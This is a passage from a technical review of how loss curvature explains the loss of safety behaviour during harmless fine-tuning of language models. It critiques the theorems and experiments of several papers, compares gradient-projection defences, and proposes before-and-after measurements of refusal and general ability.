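For example, let the fine-tuning loss be xy − y and the safety loss 50x², with both weights starting at zero. The first gradient is (0, −1), so training at first increases only y, which has no effect on safety. But the slope of the fine-tuning loss in the x direction equals y, so as y grows, training also pushes x below zero. At time t = 0.1, x has moved by −0.005 and the safety loss has risen by 0.00125. At t = 0.2, x has moved by −0.02 and the safety loss has risen by 0.02, sixteen times as much.

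This run would pass a check on the first gradient. But removing the x component from every step would stop the drift completely, so the mechanism is not evidence against projection methods that act throughout training. These methods can still fail if the sensitive directions rotate as the weights change.

### What the theorems establish

Springer and colleagues state their result under three conditions, where F is the safety Fisher matrix at the start.

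1. F has d eigenvalues of at least λ, and the remaining eigenvalues add up to at most a small number ε.
2. The first gradient is almost perpendicular to the d sensitive directions, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. The path accelerates into those directions, with ‖F^½PH_ft g‖ ≥ γ. The factor F^½ weights each direction by the square root of its curvature.

Their first theorem says that the safety loss rises by at least half the squared, curvature-weighted displacement in the sensitive directions, minus an error of order ‖Δ‖³. The second says that this displacement is at least

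½γt² − √λmax × εt − an error of order t³

where λmax is the largest eigenvalue of F. The drift of order t² therefore follows from the conditions, provided that t is large enough for the first term to exceed the second and small enough to keep the last one negligible.

The fourth-power law does not follow from the theorems. Together they show that the increase in loss is at least γ²t⁴/8 minus an error that can be as large as a constant times t³, because the update's length grows in proportion to t. For small t, t³ is larger than t⁴, so this lower bound can be negative in the range where the law should apply. The formal statement of the law also multiplies by λ, although γ already includes the curvature.

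The missing terms can change how much the safety loss rises. If the safety loss in the example above is changed to 50(x + ½y²)², its curvatures at the start are still 100 and 0, and all three conditions still hold with γ = 10. But the floor of this valley bends the same way as the training path, and at t = 0.1 the safety loss has risen by less than a hundred-millionth. If the valley bends the other way, as in 50(x − ½y²)², the loss rises by 0.005, four times as much as in the straight valley. The rise therefore depends on how the safety valley curves as well as on H_ft.

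Even slight curvature along a nearly flat direction also changes the early growth of the safety loss. If the curvature along y is 0.01, first-order movement adds 0.005t² to the loss, which exceeds the fourth-power term until t = 0.02. The theorems support only the claim that starting at right angles to the sensitive directions does not guarantee safety, which is weaker than Springer and colleagues' claim that safety degradation is structurally inevitable under their conditions. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent with tiny steps, so it does not describe Adam directly.

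### What the experiments measured

To test the first condition, Springer and colleagues computed gradients on 100 safe replies, compressed them and examined the eigenvalues of the resulting Fisher matrices. The eigenvalues fell off sharply, but a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so some of this drop comes from the sample size.

They also fine-tuned two small models on several datasets and had another language model score the harmfulness of their replies from 1 to 5. After full fine-tuning on 100 GSM8K problems, Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 1.24 to 3.42, while Llama-3.2-3B's rose only from 1.11 to 1.38. With LoRA, Llama's score after the same problems was 1.10, slightly below where it started, so harmless fine-tuning did not always make the models less safe.

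For each finished update, they calculated an overlap score, a compressed version of ΔᵀFΔ. The score separated most datasets of bad medical or financial advice from harmless ones with full fine-tuning, but not with LoRA. It tests whether curvature at the start predicts the damage from a finished update. Developers can't use it as a warning before training, because calculating it requires that update.

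The experiments measured neither γ nor growth with the fourth power of time. Springer and colleagues think the second-order calculation takes too much compute, but H_ft g is a single Hessian–vector product, so someone with the weights and a sample of safety data could estimate the acceleration with modest compute.

Guo and colleagues report a different change in curvature. Extra safety training lowered the largest eigenvalues of the safety Fisher matrix about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised the largest eigenvalue for one of the last layer's matrices by a factor of 11.2, while the corresponding eigenvalue for a science test rose by a factor of 1.2. They conclude that fine-tuning sharpens a narrow pathway that leads to refusals.

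But they used the empirical Fisher with refusals as the target replies, so its eigenvalues would fall when the model learned to refuse and rise when it stopped, even if the true curvature stayed the same. In another test, they copied the last layer's internal state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one and recovered 96.9% of the preference for refusing over complying. Almost nothing comes after that layer except the conversion to token scores, so copying its state should recover most of the preference wherever the damage had occurred.

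*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* gives more direct evidence that curvature can erase fine-tuned behaviour. It covers the reverse case, in which Pythia-70M, a very small open model, is fine-tuned and then trained again on pretraining data. The researchers split each step's effect on the fine-tuning loss into a slope term and a curvature term. When the fine-tuning mix had a larger share of new data, the loss became sharper along the direction of the later updates, and the curvature term mattered more. Fine-tuned behaviour could therefore disappear even when the fine-tuning and pretraining gradients did not conflict.

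The Pythia result suggests that mixing pretraining data into safety training could make refusals more durable. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that early exposure to an ability's data protects that ability later. However, the Pythia experiment did not involve refusals, and it measured the loss increase due to curvature in single steps, not how a training path bends into a sensitive subspace.

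### Does safety have directions of its own?

Protecting a sensitive subspace is most useful when safety depends on few directions and other abilities depend little on those directions. The first condition can hold without the second. Suppose the safety loss has curvatures of 100 and 0 along two axes, and the general loss has curvatures of 100 and 1 along the same axes. Safety then depends only on the first axis, but general ability also depends mostly on it. Blocking updates along that axis would protect both during later fine-tuning, but it would hinder any new task or safety training that requires changes along it.

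There is fairly good evidence that safety behaviour depends on only a few directions in weight space. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that gradients from different safety examples lie in a low-dimensional subspace, which a single refusal example almost spans. Guo and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for safety, compared with 27% of that for science questions.

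Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the second property in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and took the main singular directions of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. Then they fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems mixed with some harmful examples, and compared the part of the update inside the candidate subspace with the part inside an equal number of random directions.

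In Qwen2.5-3B, the full update raised arithmetic accuracy from 61% to 73% and the harmfulness score from 1.47 to 1.99. Keeping only the part of the update in the top half of the candidate directions gave 65% and 1.69, while keeping only the part in random directions gave 64% and 1.57. The candidate directions therefore carried more of both the harm and the learning than random ones did, and removing them from an update reduced both. When Ponkshe and colleagues compared whole updates, those from useful and harmful data overlapped more with each other than the harmful ones did with the alignment update. Harmful and harmless prompts also produced overlapping patterns of activation.

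These results are evidence against the popular method of finding a safety subspace from the main singular directions of the alignment update, and against any defence that assumes the subspace is exclusive to safety. They do not rule out every safety subspace, because alignment may not have moved the weights most in the directions where the safety loss is sharpest.

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, argue that safety behaviour occupies a distinct region of parameter space. They measured three models' loss on each prompt in a harmful set, before and after fine-tuning. The losses before and after correlated at 0.85 to 0.99, compared with −0.47 to 0.86 on other kinds of text. They infer that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour without erasing it.

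The correlation is weak support for that conclusion, because it would stay at 1 if every loss changed by the same amount. Their loss also measures how well the model predicts harmful text, and a model could keep the same pattern of losses while refusing far less often. Their repair method is more informative. It raises the loss on harmful text in a direction corrected by the inverse Hessian of the task loss, much like the H⁻¹g step, and they report fewer harmful replies with task performance intact. But such a direction can exist even if safety and other abilities share much of the weight space.

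In *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) propose that pretraining creates a wide basin in which basic abilities survive, and that later training creates smaller basins inside it for mathematics, safety or coding. On this account, a model can lose its safety behaviour by leaving the safety basin but keep its basic abilities by staying inside the wider one, even if no direction in weight space affects only safety.

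Some defences leave this overlap in place and only discourage movement. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) adds a Fisher-based penalty on movement in alignment-sensitive directions. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that a method designed to preserve the geometry of refusals kept much more safety behaviour than ordinary LoRA when models were fine-tuned on GSM8K, with competitive accuracy.

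### Abilities lost in safety training

The same tools can also protect general ability during safety training. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a version of the gradient projection that Ma and colleagues studied. Their method computes two average gradients, one on about 200 examples of helpful answers and one on about 200 examples that test truthfulness. It removes both directions from every safety gradient, whether or not they conflict with it, and recomputes them every few steps.

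They applied this to two chat models during SFT on safety data, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The table compares the method with averaging the old and new weights, and with mixing 10,000 general examples into the training data. Higher scores are better. StrongReject and WildChat measure how safely a model handles harmful requests, and SimpleQA measures how well it answers short factual questions.

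| Model | Safety training | StrongReject | WildChat | IFEval | MMLU | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 56.6 | 15.8 | 67.3 | 71.1 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT, then DPO | 99.9 | 59.4 | 43.3 | 69.0 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With weight averaging | 83.3 | 36.0 | 62.1 | 70.2 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With general data | 75.7 | 17.6 | 59.2 | 66.7 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With projection | 94.5 | 45.8 | 57.7 | 70.0 | 3.3 |
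| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 44.8 | 16.0 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT, then DPO | 95.5 | 65.8 | 51.9 | 72.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | With weight averaging | 73.4 | 50.0 | 60.4 | 72.9 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | With general data | 73.2 | 35.2 | 56.9 | 70.9 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | With projection | 97.1 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 70.6 | 3.0 |

On Qwen, projection kept nearly all of the original instruction-following score and the safety gain, though MMLU fell slightly more than it did without projection. On Llama, projection recovered a little over half of the lost instruction following but reduced the safety gain on WildChat by about a third. Gentler ordinary safety training might have reached a similar compromise, and only comparing the two methods' trade-off curves between safety and retained abilities could show whether it would.

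Sun and colleagues summarize the results with an average gain, which projection raises from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama. The individual scores are a much better guide, because the average uses each score's percentage change from the original model, which gives small changes in low scores a lot of weight. The 2.5-point difference on SimpleQA accounts for about 86% of the improvement on Qwen. On Llama, the average would be slightly worse with projection if SimpleQA were left out.

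The results depended on the choice of reference data. In a test with DPO alone on Qwen, the SimpleQA score was 1.9 when Sun and colleagues projected away only the helpfulness gradient, and 3.2 when they projected away only the truthfulness gradient. The directions also became outdated during training. When they were never recomputed, the score ended at 1.5, about the same as with no projection. In a timing comparison for SFT, the method took 61% longer than ordinary training, but less time than mixing in general data.

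In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) use a stricter projection during reinforcement learning for safety. They run general text through the original model, compute each layer's activation covariance, and discard every eigenvector whose eigenvalue exceeds 0.0005. They restrict the safety gradient to the remaining input directions. They also drop the usual KL-divergence penalty, which pulls the model back toward its less safe starting point.

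Because the threshold is above zero, the protection is only approximate. Niu and colleagues also prove that a small enough projected step does not make the safety objective worse, but this guarantee is modest because it would hold even if the projection removed the whole update. In their experiments, the method used 40% of a public safety dataset and outperformed existing methods on seven safety benchmarks, with almost no loss on seven tests of general ability.

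### Testing safety before and after

A model can get a perfect score on harmful requests by refusing everything, or avoid refusing harmless ones by answering everything. Anyone who fine-tunes a chat model, or gives it more safety training, therefore needs three measurements, each taken before and after the training.

- **Refusal of harmful requests.** The sample needs to be large enough to reveal rare failures. HEx-PHI has 330 requests, so even a model that complies with none of them could still have a true rate of nearly 1% on similar ones.
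- **Refusal of harmless requests.** Include ordinary questions and ones that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. XSTest contains both harmless and unsafe prompts, and a single combined score hides which kind the model gets wrong. Sun and colleagues report one XSTest number under safety, so their table cannot show whether over-refusal changed.
- **General ability.** The checklist for claims of less forgetting applies here too. MMLU alone would have missed most of the damage to instruction following in the safety-trained Llama model.

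During ordinary fine-tuning, safety should be measured at several checkpoints, since Guo and colleagues saw most of the damage after only 100 examples. If refusals have weakened, a small set of safety examples may restore them, but this is another round of safety training and can itself weaken the model's abilities. All three measurements should then be repeated, with particular attention to harmless requests, because a small set containing only refusals could teach the model to refuse too much.
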